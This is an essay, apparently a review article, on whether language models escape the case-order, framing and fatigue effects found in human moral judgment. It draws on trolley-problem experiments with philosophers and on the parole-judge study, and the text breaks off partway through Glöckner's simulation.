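# Whether language models escape the order effects and attention limits of human moral judges

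## What would it take for a moral judge to be free of presentation effects?

A presentation effect is a change in a moral verdict caused by how someone presents a case rather than by what happens in it. Psychologists and philosophers have studied such effects in people for decades. More recently, researchers have looked for them in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This matters because moral philosophy relies heavily on verdicts about particular cases. Human verdicts are unsteady, and a program that never tires might give steadier ones.

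The best-known cases belong to the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later reworked. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge above the track and can stop the trolley by pushing a very large man off the bridge, which will kill him. Many people approve of throwing the switch but condemn the push, although each act trades one life for five.

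Suppose two people read the pair in opposite orders. Anna reads the switch case first and approves, then reads the footbridge case and condemns the push. Ben reads the footbridge case first and also condemns the push. Having just refused to kill one person to save five, he sees the switch case as similar and condemns that too. Nothing in the switch case itself explains why they disagree about it. This is a case-order effect, a change in the verdict on one case that comes from which other cases the judge decided before it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, found order effects on trolley cases even among professional philosophers.

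Once Anna and Ben have both read the two cases, they have the same information, so any remaining difference between their verdicts is due to the order. Ben may have learned something about the switch from the footbridge, but if so, Anna should revise her first answer after reading it too.

### Case verdicts as data for principles

The disagreement matters because most moral philosophers use such verdicts as evidence, through a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in the light of argument and theory. A person starts from verdicts, looks for principles that would account for them and extend to new cases, and revises one or the other where they conflict until they agree.

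Anna and Ben end up with different general principles because they read the two stories in different orders. Anna's verdicts suggest a principle that distinguishes killing someone as a side effect of a rescue from killing someone as the means of it, while Ben's fit a flat ban on killing one person to save five.

To guard against bad input, Rawls admitted only "considered" judgments, from people who are well informed, who are not frightened or upset, and who have nothing to gain from the answer. He also excluded verdicts that people reach with hesitation. Encyclopedia.com's entry, also titled *Reflective Equilibrium*, excludes judgments that are not stable over time as well. Ben's verdict on the switch ought to be excluded, but he has no way of knowing that. He may feel no hesitation, and an order effect shows up only when somebody compares him with people who read the cases in the opposite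 order.

Joseph Raz argued that low confidence in a verdict is no reason to exclude it before reflection begins, and David Lewis treated intuitions as simply opinions, all of which should be considered. On their view, reflection itself should remove the mistakes. That can work, but only if a person has plenty of other verdicts that aren't biased in the same direction by the same cause.

So the method needs many verdicts that are free of presentation effects. In its full form, a person would consider every principle that might plausibly fit and all the relevant arguments for and against, including thought experiments, which are an important kind of argument. The Stanford entry calls this "an impossibly demanding method". It also reports Michael DePaul's suggestion that a sufficiently large number of cases would expose principles that match our verdicts only by accident. People lose patience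 after rather few cases, so a language model could help by judging more of them.

### What the machine's advocates claim

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, start from the complaint that "we are suboptimal information processors, moral judges, and moral agents". They propose software that takes a user's own moral criteria, gathers the relevant facts and recommends an action. They model it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary being who knows every non-moral fact and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Consistency here means that the software returns the same output whenever the criteria, relevant facts and kind of request are the same. They also expect the software to help with reflective equilibrium. A user with utilitarian criteria who balks at advice to give away most of her income has to revise either the criteria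 or her reaction. They are specifying a program that applies rules its user enters. A language model does not work that way, and nobody can simply stipulate that it will be consistent.

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) describe a transplant surgeon woken by the hospital at 3 a.m. who has a few minutes to decide which patient should get a kidney. An AI, they write, "will not forget or fail to attend to any information". Their proposed system learns from people's choices between pairs of patients, then predicts what the surgeon would choose if he were informed, unconfused and impartial. They say that order and wording are among the things that make people inconsistent, and they hope that an AI that learned how these effects work could predict the verdict of someone who had seen a case presented both ways.

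If ten yes-or-no features describe each patient in their kidney example, there are 1,024 possible patients and 523,776 possible pairs. A person who judged one pair a minute, eight hours a day, every day, would need almost three years. A program could get through them far sooner. But with thirty features, there are more than a billion possible patients and roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ pairs, too many for any machine to get through. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that there are soon too many comparisons to put to participants and too many interactions to compute. "Exhaustive" testing of a moral principle can only mean testing it on far more cases than a person could manage, and someone still has to choose those cases.

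The claim is newer and more hedged when it is made about language models and their successors. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that future AIs should make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous, cleverer and faster than people. (Bentham's Bulldog is a blogger whom Forethought, the research group that hosted him, identifies as Matthew Adelstein.) In a companion essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, he expects that a superintelligence would not show "biases of the standard sorts". He grants that current AIs lack consistent and stable preferences, and that careful reflection might make a system's beliefs coherent without correcting them if they started out wrong.

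Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, defend existing models with evidence about thoroughness within a case. Philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should mention for each of several hundred dilemmas, and Zhu and Lazar had models write their own. Three frontier models' checklists covered 84 to 89% of the content of the philosophers' checklists. In a comparison of eleven models on 100 dilemmas, picked to favor the humans, points that only the models made outnumbered points that only the philosophers made by 2.26 to 1. This suggests attention that doesn't lapse, but a very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81%, so writing a checklist may be too easy a task to distinguish a careful judge from a careless one. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* also describes an experiment in which several models did significantly worse than people when the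 relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant details.

Others want to run reflective equilibrium itself on a machine. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a formal account of the method, with algorithms that run on language models. Whether models have the advantage over human judges in practice is an empirical question, and the evidence covers several different effects.

### The effects that "order" runs together

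People use "order effect" for at least three things, and other presentation effects sit close by. The switch case can illustrate all of them.

| Effect | What varies | In the switch case |
|---|---|---|
| Case-order effect | The cases the judge decided earlier | The footbridge comes before it or after it |
| Evidence-order effect | The order of the facts within one case | The reader learns first about the five, or first about the one |
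| Position bias | The place of an answer option on the page | "Permissible" is option A or option B |
| Framing effect | The description of the same facts | The switch "saves five" or "kills one" |
| Prompt sensitivity (models) | The wording of the instructions or question | "Is this permissible?" or "Is this morally acceptable?" |
| Fatigue (people) | How long the judge has been at work | It is the first case of the day or the eightieth |
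| Long-context degradation (models) | The amount of text before the question | It stands alone or follows two hundred pages |

A judge can be immune to one presentation effect and highly prone to another. Case order can matter only to a judge who carries something over from the earlier case, while position bias requires no memory and can distort the answer to a single multiple-choice question. Machines don't get tired, but that rules out only one of the effects in the table.

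### How a language model arrives at a verdict

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It writes a verdict in the same way, one token at a time. Many current models write out a long stretch of reasoning before the verdict, and they compute each new token from the reasoning already written as well as from the prompt.

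Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, see a reason for distrust here: statistical likelihoods in language drive the advice, and no concern for truth stands behind it. That is a good reason not to defer to a model. It matters less if the aim is to use the model as an instrument, since an instrument needs no concern for truth so long as its readings follow the right features of the case. Whether they do depends partly on a setting called the sampling temperature, *T*. If token *i* has score *zᵢ*, its probability is

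*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)*

In an invented example, a model has only two possible continuations, "permissible" with a score of 2 and "wrong" with a score of 1. It picks "permissible" 73% of the time at *T* = 1, 88% at *T* = 0.5, and close to 100% as *T* approaches zero. A researcher who asks a thousand times at zero will get "permissible" every time, which looks like firm conviction even though the model favors that answer only 73 to 27 at *T* = 1. If placing the footbridge case earlier in the text raises the score for "wrong" by 1.2, the researcher will get "wrong" every time instead. A low temperature removes the chance variation but not the presentation effect.

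Even a temperature of zero does not make commercial systems fully deterministic, as Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. Other researchers want a model's answers to vary. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares repeated samples from a single model with the distribution of many people's judgments, partly because a deterministic answer misrepresents a question on which people disagree.

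A model's context window is the text it can take into account when it produces the next token, including the instructions, the conversation so far, the case and the answer options. If the footbridge case is in the window, it can affect the verdict on the switch case. A fresh session prevents this because it carries over nothing from earlier queries. This is an advantage over people, who can't unread the footbridge case. But the order of the facts, the position of the options and the choice of words can still affect the verdict in a fresh session, because any question must have some order and some wording. Experimenters can only vary these and check whether the verdict changes.

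### Irrelevant factors, and why steadiness is not enough

This assumes that somebody can tell which factors should make no difference. Tennant and colleagues list three kinds: remarks irrelevant to the case, the moral view the user would like to hear, and structural features such as the order of the arguments and the number of conversational turns they take. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg prefer to ask people which features should not count, so that the judges themselves accept the standard. Both approaches easily rule out order, because nobody would defend a verdict on the switch case by saying that the footbridge case came first.

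Wording is a harder case, because two descriptions can state the same facts and still lead readers to different guesses about the facts they leave out. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann used a story in which Carl can divert a shark from five swimmers toward a lone fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make loud noises, which would save the five. For others, the claim ended by saying that this would kill the fisherman. A commenter on the article objected that "kill" might suggest an intention to kill, which could matter morally. Horvath and Wiegmann replied that nothing in the story gives Carl such an intention, and that it would hardly bear on what he should do anyway. Their reply seems right here, but it rests on an argument about this particular story.

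A judge free of presentation effects still changes its verdict when the facts change, but not when only the presentation does. Tennant and colleagues give the example of a person who has promised to meet a friend for coffee and ought to keep that promise, until they learn on the way that their child has had a medical emergency.

A judge must be stable to be reliable, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 cases, once in each of two orders, and reverses 20 of them. If every case has one right answer, one verdict in each reversed pair is wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are wrong. In general, a reversal rate of *f* implies an average error rate of at least *f*/2. The argument is weaker for dilemmas on which reasonable people differ, because neither answer is necessarily wrong. Tennant and colleagues, who chose dilemmas of that kind, compare the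 reversing judge to someone who gets 4 from 3 + 1 and 5 from 1 + 3. The comparison is somewhat unfair to a judge who is truly undecided, though such a judge ought to report the indecision instead of giving two firm and opposite verdicts.

A judge who never reverses a verdict can still have any error rate from zero to 100%. One who always picks the first option will give the same answer whenever a question is repeated, though swapping the options will reveal the bias. One who answers "wrong" to every case will pass both tests, but his verdicts are just as useless.

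De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, produced something like this gap in a real model. They had Gemma-4 4B, a small model, write competing arguments about dilemmas from classic novels and judge which were better, and they rewarded the winners. If its preference between two arguments depended on which came first, they scored the pair as a tie. After training, the share of its verdicts that flipped when they reversed the options fell from 14.3% to 6.6% across 680 ambiguous moral scenarios. Its judgment did not improve to match. When everyday conflicts were told from each side, it sided with the narrator both times in 44.0% of them, down from 45.3%. It accepted the user's framing of a problem more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%) and picked the right moral for a fable less often (53.4%, down from 56.5%).

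They also tried the untrained model with four worked examples in the prompt. That cut the flips to 2.1%, the lowest rate of any version, and the model took the narrator's side much less often. But it now accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, which counting only the flips would not show.

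## How far do order and framing move philosophers' verdicts?

Whether a language model would be a steadier moral judge than people depends partly on how steady people are. Most early experiments on how presentation affects moral judgment used students and other volunteers without philosophical training. Philosophers responded with what they call the expertise defense. Laypeople's poor intuitions about infinite series are no reason to distrust mathematicians, so perhaps undergraduates' shifting answers to trolley problems are no reason to distrust ethicists. Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, points out that this defense can mean two things. Philosophers might have better intuitions, which order and wording affect less, or they might have intuitions as unstable as anyone's but use them more wisely, discarding the fleeting and uncertain ones before they build a theory.

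Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases to philosophers, academics from other fields and people without advanced degrees, and varied which case came first. Some pairs contrasted killing as a means with killing as a side effect, as the footbridge and switch cases do. Others contrasted an act with an omission, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer him one's own. Pairs about moral luck described two people who behave identically, say by driving drunk, but only one of whom kills somebody. Order shifted all three groups' verdicts by similar amounts. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, collected figures from this and other experiments. For one of the trolley-like pairs, 70% of respondents rated the two killings as equally good or bad when killing as a means came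 first, compared with 54% when it came second.

The general principles at the end of the questionnaire included the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same death as a side effect. Among philosophers who had read the side-effect cases first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read them second. The order of the moral luck cases also affected endorsement, although the doctrine has nothing to do with luck. Rini reports that about two-thirds of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when both kinds of pair were in one order, and less than a third did when both were reversed.

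Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected that training had made philosophers better at rationalizing, that is, at bringing their principles into line with their verdicts even when the order of the cases had helped produce those verdicts. That would be a problem for reflective equilibrium, which consists of this kind of adjustment. But the results were mixed. Order did not change philosophers' views on whether killing is worse than letting die, though it did change other people's.

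### The 2015 experiment

Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They chose cases so famous that a philosopher who had read one could guess the next.

Everyone read a version of the switch case ("Switch") with a runaway boxcar in place of the trolley, and one other case. In "Push", the rescuer shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. In "Drop", the rescuer pulls a lever that drops the victim through a trapdoor, without physical contact. Participants rated each act on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Half were told to reflect on arguments for and against the act, on variants of the case and on other ways of describing it, and they saw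 the question only after a 15-second delay. They slowed down, from a median of 49 seconds on the first case to 98.

| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

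Reading another case first moved Switch's rating from the good side of the midpoint to the bad side. It also made people less likely to see a moral difference between the two acts. When Switch came first, 24% rated it the same as Push, and when it came second, 45% did. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% and 70%. Fatigue can hardly explain this, because these were the opening questions and people who weren't told to reflect typically spent less than a minute on each.

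Philosophers showed about the same order effects as other academics, in a sample large enough to reveal even a small difference between the groups. Order had less effect on whether philosophers rated the two cases alike, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .08). Order affected professors specializing in ethics more than the remaining philosophers. Of the ethics specialists, 26% rated the pair alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the others. That contrast also fell just short of significance (*p* = .06) and was one of many comparisons, so it is weak evidence that specialists are more susceptible to order and no evidence that they are less so.

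Among the philosophers, 77% said they already knew the trolley problem and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. Order affected each group's verdicts about as much as everyone else's. The groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from familiarity, a stable opinion or expertise.

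The reflection instructions made people harsher toward Push and Drop, and less likely to rate the two cases alike (39%, against 54% without the instructions). But they didn't make people's verdicts depend any less on the order of the cases.

Participants then faced a choice that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had made famous. A disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. Program A saves 200 for certain, and Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved under each option, and others read how many would die. A similar story about a nuclear meltdown gave much the same results. On the first such case they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Philosophers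 who called themselves experts on framing effects were no less susceptible.

Responding differently to the two wordings might be reasonable if readers take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "600 will die" to mean at least 600. It would then be sensible to gamble under the second wording but not the first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have influenced people just as much on the second such case they saw. Instead, their choices moved closer to an even split once they had answered a case with the opposite wording. Experts would also know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

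Indifference is a more serious worry than misreading. Both programs save 200 people on average and participants had to pick one, so someone with no preference may let the wording decide. That choice wouldn't be mistaken, but it would be arbitrary, and therefore poor evidence for or against a principle about risk.

The 2012 finding that order affects philosophers' endorsement of the Doctrine of the Double Effect did not replicate. This time 59% endorsed it when Switch came first and 62% when Switch came second, a small difference in the opposite direction from 2012. The confidence interval ran from 12 points in that direction to 6 in the other, which rules out an effect as large as the earlier 16 points under these conditions. But the conditions differed from those in 2012, because half of the participants had instructions to reflect, half read Drop instead of Push, and all of them answered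 the disease and nuclear questions before they reached the principle. Only 66 philosophers took something close to the original test without knowing of the earlier research, too few to show whether the original effect replicates.

The choice of examples still influenced philosophers' principles somewhat. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than doing so impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. But the claim that order alone changes which principles philosophers accept rests on the 2012 experiment.

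### Why Switch moves and Push hardly does

Verdicts on Switch moved a full point, and verdicts on Push moved 0.3. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel found the same asymmetry when they gave people five trolley cases, starting with either the act people find most agreeable or the one they find least agreeable. In Demaree-Cotton's table of their results, the share who said the agent should not turn the trolley in Switch rose from 32% to 68% when the least agreeable case came first. The share who said the agent should not act in the footbridge case rose from 76% to 80%, which could easily be chance. Wiegmann and his colleagues propose that a verdict moves only if people normally approve of the act and a case they condemn comes immediately before it.

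Each order had only 25 people, too few to detect a shift as small as the one Schwitzgebel and Cushman found for Push. So the rule is probably too strict, and verdicts on condemned acts do shift a little.

Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann later proposed an explanation based on which causes and effects the reader has in mind. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann, 2023) sets out and tests it. In Push, the shove kills the man, and his death saves the five. In Switch, turning the trolley saves the five and separately kills the one. On this account, a person who starts with Switch attends to the path from the act to the rescue. Push has no such path separate from the death, so seeing Switch first doesn't change the verdict on Push. A person who starts with Push attends to the path from the act to the death. Switch also contains such a path, which now stands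 out, so approval of Switch falls.

On the rival, emotional explanation, Push arouses an aversion that lingers while the person reads Switch, but calmly weighing the numbers in Switch does not reduce the aversion that Push arouses afterward. Both accounts predict this asymmetry, so distinguishing them requires unusual cases. Wiegmann and Waldmann invented one in which the rescuer pushes the five people off the track and the train goes on to kill someone farther along. Its causal structure does not map onto that of Push, and they found no order effect between the two cases, as their theory predicts.

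Mihailov and colleagues first repeated the standard experiment with 162 people. Order changed verdicts on Switch (*d* = 0.60) but not on Push. When they replaced the push with a remote-controlled trapdoor, the gap between the cases still depended on order, but more weakly, and neither verdict changed significantly on its own. They then replaced the people in the scenarios with teacups. In one case, someone can divert a toy train from five cups toward one, and in the other, someone can throw a cup in the way of a toy truck. Participants showed no order effect when asked whether the act broke a household rule against breaking teacups, though the causal structure was the same as before. When asked whether the agent should do it, they found throwing more acceptable after diverting, and diverting less acceptable after throwing.

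Mihailov and colleagues conclude that the causal theory does better overall but needs more work. That seems a little generous, since the theory predicted neither of the teacup results. A simpler factor may also contribute, which is that opinion on Switch is close to the middle of the scale. A small influence there can change which side a person takes, much as a language model's answer is easiest to move when it is near an even split. But the average rating for Drop was also close to the middle, and it moved only half as far as the rating for Switch.

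*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) describes five studies in which 1,023 people, overwhelmingly laypeople, ruled on pairs of life-or-death cases. In one pair, a patient with either multiple sclerosis or depression wants to end his life in the hospital so that his organs can save two other people. Again, order changed the verdict on one case in a pair but not the other. In some pairs, however, the verdict that changed became less like the one before it, so anyone correcting for order afterward can't assume that later verdicts always move toward earlier ones.

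### Other framings and other experts

Horvath and Wiegmann went beyond order effects and tested five well-known framings on moral philosophers and laypeople in a preregistered experiment. One was the shark story, with its question about saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman. Another was a version of the choice between a sure rescue and a gamble. The other three concerned mental accounting (treating the same cost differently depending on what people group it with), the perspective from which someone describes an act, and decoys (extra options that should not affect the choice between the original ones).

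With all five scenarios combined, framing shifted the verdicts of both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat larger in laypeople, but the difference was not significant. When the scenarios were analyzed separately, framing significantly affected philosophers only in the rescue gamble. Laypeople also responded to the wording of the shark question. Under a looser statistical criterion, framing had a significant effect in three scenarios for philosophers and four for laypeople.

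So philosophers may have an advantage on the shark story. But Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that the result for that story would not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests, while the result for the gamble would. They also point out that nobody could have predicted without experiments which framings philosophers would resist. A philosopher who knows she resists some framings therefore still doesn't know which of her verdicts to trust.

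Changing the perspective had no effect on either group, although earlier work had reported one. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich had asked whether "you", or a man named Jim, must shoot one captive to save the rest. Among philosophers, 36% said the shooting was obligatory for "you" and 9% said so for Jim. Among laypeople, the figures were 19% for "you" and 53% for Jim. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, thinks the later, larger experiment disconfirmed this bias. He is equally doubtful of a report that the smell of a disinfectant changes philosophers' moral judgments. The evidence on order and on the rescue gamble is much stronger.

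Other experiments on experts have mostly counted against the expertise defense. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, by Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer, tested the philosopher Peter Unger's claim that people would stop condemning the push if the story offered extra, irrelevant options. They gave such stories to laypeople and expert moral philosophers, and overall the added options raised ratings of the push. Guido Löhr asked philosophers about several versions of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Horvath reports that these philosophers were somewhat more consistent than laypeople, but that 29% of them contradicted themselves.

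Horvath concludes that expertise in judging cases by intuition is "largely a myth". He compares philosophers with chess players. A player of international master strength loses to an average club player less than 1% of the time. Even chess masters show some order effects, but these hardly matter because their judgment is so much better than an amateur's. Philosophers' verdicts on cases look much like everyone else's. Chess players also learn from thousands of positions with prompt, clear feedback, which nobody can give a philosopher about the footbridge case.

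Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite evidence that philosophers do unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers. These effects therefore don't mean that philosophers reason badly, but skill at problems with checkable answers apparently does little to keep their verdicts about Switch stable.

### Does an earlier case give a reason to revise?

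Two papers in the journal *Synthese* challenged the assumption behind all of this, that a verdict is worse if it depends on order. In *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017), Horne and Livengood distinguish two effects that researchers had treated as one. In an updating effect, a person answers differently about a second case after reading a first. In what they call a genuine ordering effect, people who have by then seen all the same material still disagree because they saw it in different orders. Updating alone is not a sign of unreliability, because the earlier case might be relevant. For example, someone who condemns Push may notice for the first time that Switch also involves killing a person who was in no danger.

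Most of the experiments record each verdict as soon as the person has read the case, so they can't separate the two. The participants who read Switch first gave it a 3.2 before they had seen Push. Perhaps they would have said 4.2 if asked again at the end.

Schwitzgebel has replied that the participants, as experts, were unlikely to learn anything about a famous pair of cases from a brief questionnaire. This is persuasive up to a point. An ethicist who has taught the trolley problem for years has already had every chance to consider how Push bears on Switch. At most, the questionnaire reminded her of a consideration she already knew. If such reminders change her verdict, then it depends on what she happens to be attending to.

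His other reply is weaker. He notes that participants gave their opinion of the Doctrine of the Double Effect after reading all the cases, so the 2012 shift from 62% to 46% counts as a genuine ordering effect even by Horne and Livengood's definition. He is right about that, but the finding failed to replicate. In 2015, philosophers who had read the same cases in opposite orders endorsed the doctrine at nearly the same rate, roughly as one would expect if order affects verdicts while people are reading the cases but the effect then disappears.

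The updating explanation can't account for the framing results. The 79% and the 32% come from the first rescue gamble that people saw, and the two wordings describe the same outcomes, so neither group had information that the other lacked.

Horne and Livengood also argue that a ban on order-sensitive judgment would rule out too much, since perception, memory, testimony and careful reasoning are all sensitive to order. Schwitzgebel agrees that the existence of an effect is not enough to settle the question. The answer depends on how large and how common the effects are, and he puts the typical shift in his own experiments at 10 to 20 percentage points.

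In the other *Synthese* paper, Rini finds the results odd for a different reason. A philosopher who knows the trolley problem should report the view she already holds. Peter Singer would not need to consult his intuitions again if you asked him for the hundredth time whether distance matters to the duty to help. Order affects some philosophers anyway, which suggests that they have no settled view. Rawls would have excluded such verdicts from the start, and if philosophers don't build theories on them, the order effects do little harm.

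In the 2015 experiment, the verdicts of philosophers who said they had a stable opinion shifted as much as those of philosophers who didn't, so they don't seem to know which of their verdicts are settled. Self-reports are an imperfect test, since few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable. But Rini herself grants that philosophers can't tell by introspection whether order affects them.

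### How many verdicts flip?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing effects leave moral intuitions unjustified unless an independent argument supports them. Demaree-Cotton accepts that a belief loses its justification if it is likely enough to be wrong, but asks how likely error is. If 90% of people approve of an act under one presentation and 20% under another, then about 70 people in every 100 would have answered differently had the presentation changed. If the figures are 88% and 66%, only about 22 would have. She applied this subtraction to the published experiments and found that, even where the effect was significant, on average 80% of people would have given the same verdict either way. The remaining 20% compares with the 45% that Sinnott-Armstrong gave as an example of an unacceptable risk of error.

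This usefully corrects the idea that order can make people say anything, but the subtraction counts only the net change. Suppose 70% of people approve in one order and 50% in the other. Perhaps 20% switched from approval to disapproval and nobody switched the other way. But 35% could have switched one way and 15% the other, so that half of all verdicts changed and the difference was still 20 points. The true rate of switching is at least her figure and may be much higher.

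In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong similarly argue that experiments comparing different groups of people can't accurately measure how large framing effects are. They tested the same people under different framings, covering four kinds of framing, and concluded that their results strengthen the evidence. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges that comparing groups also can't show whether everyone changes their verdicts a fifth of the time or a fifth of people change them every time.

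She also acknowledges that several influences may act at once outside the laboratory. If three independent influences each had a 20% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 49%. This only illustrates how much their combined effect could matter, because nobody had studied it.

Demaree-Cotton's method gives a less reassuring result for the rescue gamble. Philosophers' choices differed by 47 points between the two wordings, more than Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%. She leaves such experiments out of her average because choosing a course of action is not the same as judging it morally. Schwitzgebel and Cushman count the choice as a moral judgment because other people's lives are at stake. They seem to have the stronger argument, since a person deciding whether to risk 200 certain rescues can hardly avoid asking what would be right.

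The order of cases can shift people's judgments even about everyday moral situations. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, people judged a man who lies to sell a used car with a likely defect. When the buyer was a stranger in the first version and a friend in the last, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse. In the reverse order, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton includes this experiment in her table, and the shift was slightly larger than her average. That counts against her expectation that everyday moral opinions are steadier than verdicts on exotic dilemmas, though surely no change of wording would persuade anyone that torturing a child is fine.

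The stability of easy cases also wouldn't help much with testing principles. Almost every serious moral theory condemns torturing children, so that verdict can't help anyone choose between them. The Doctrine of the Double Effect gets its support from pairs like Push and Switch, in which the push seems worse to people. Among the ethics professors in the 2015 experiment, 74% rated the other act (Push or Drop) worse than Switch when Switch came first, and 44% did when Switch came second.

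## Do human judges decide differently when they are tired?

In the trolley experiments, order changed people's verdicts within a minute or two, before anyone could have grown tired. Fatigue would be a separate weakness of human judges, one that machines don't share. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg rely on it when they imagine a surgeon woken at 3 a.m. to choose between two kidney patients. But the evidence that tired people reach different verdicts is much weaker than the evidence about order, and at least part of the most famous effect has an explanation other than fatigue.

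### The parole boards

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analyzed 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, that eight experienced Israeli judges made on 50 days. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. A late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions. At the start of a session, judges ruled in the prisoner's favor about 65% of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the meal.

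The proposed explanation was that making one decision after another wears judges down, so they increasingly choose the easier option of rejecting the prisoner's request. Rejections did seem to take less work, averaging 5.2 minutes compared with 7.4 for favorable rulings, and the written verdicts were about half as long. All eight judges ruled favorably more often at the start of a session than at the end. The pattern remained after adjustment for the severity of the crime, time served, earlier imprisonments and access to a rehabilitation program.

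Danziger and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the judges' mental resources. They knew only when each case came up. When they analyzed the minutes since the last break and the number of cases already decided together, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. They took this to suggest that making decisions tires a judge more than the passage of time does, though the two measures rise together so closely that they are hard to separate. A case-order effect would also depend on the number of earlier cases rather than on elapsed time. But the recovery after meals fits fatigue better, because it isn't obvious why a meal would undo a case-order effect.

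The size of the effect made some psychologists suspicious. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% is an effect of *d* = 1.96, about three times the largest order effect on the switch case. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Lakens, who compares the effect to the difference in height between young Dutch men and women. Lakens argues that if hunger affected people that strongly, society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45. He would dismiss the study on this ground alone, which seems too quick, because an implausibly large effect may be a smaller real effect inflated by something else.

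### Which prisoners came last

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard suggested that the order of cases, rather than fatigue, might explain why prisoners did worse late in a session. The fatigue explanation assumes that the cases at the end of a session are no weaker than those at the beginning. They interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's data, these prisoners made up about a third of the cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. The researchers also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented the strongest case first.

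The presence of lawyers can't explain the whole curve, though. Even if every early case had a lawyer and every late case had none, on those figures the success rate would fall only from 35% to 15%.

Danziger and his coauthors replied that a case's position and the meal breaks still predicted rulings after they accounted for legal representation. They added that few lawyers had several clients and that the order of cases did not depend on the prison. As Chatziathanasiou points out, they had records of the prison for only five of the 50 days. They also didn't report how much the effect shrank once they accounted for lawyers. Their reply therefore supports the claim that some effect exists but gives little evidence of its size.

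### A judge who never gets tired

Glöckner showed that a curve like the one in the parole data could arise even if the order of cases was random and the judge made no mistakes. He simulated 10,000 cases, 36% of which deserved a favorable ruling, as in the real data. Favorable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavorable ones 5.21, with random variation around each average. Each session was limited to an hour. If the next case would run past that limit, the simulated judge took her break and heard that case first when she returned.

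Suppose she has five minutes left. Only 12% of the favorable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the unfavorable ones. Among the cases she can still finish, the share of favorable ones is therefore

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

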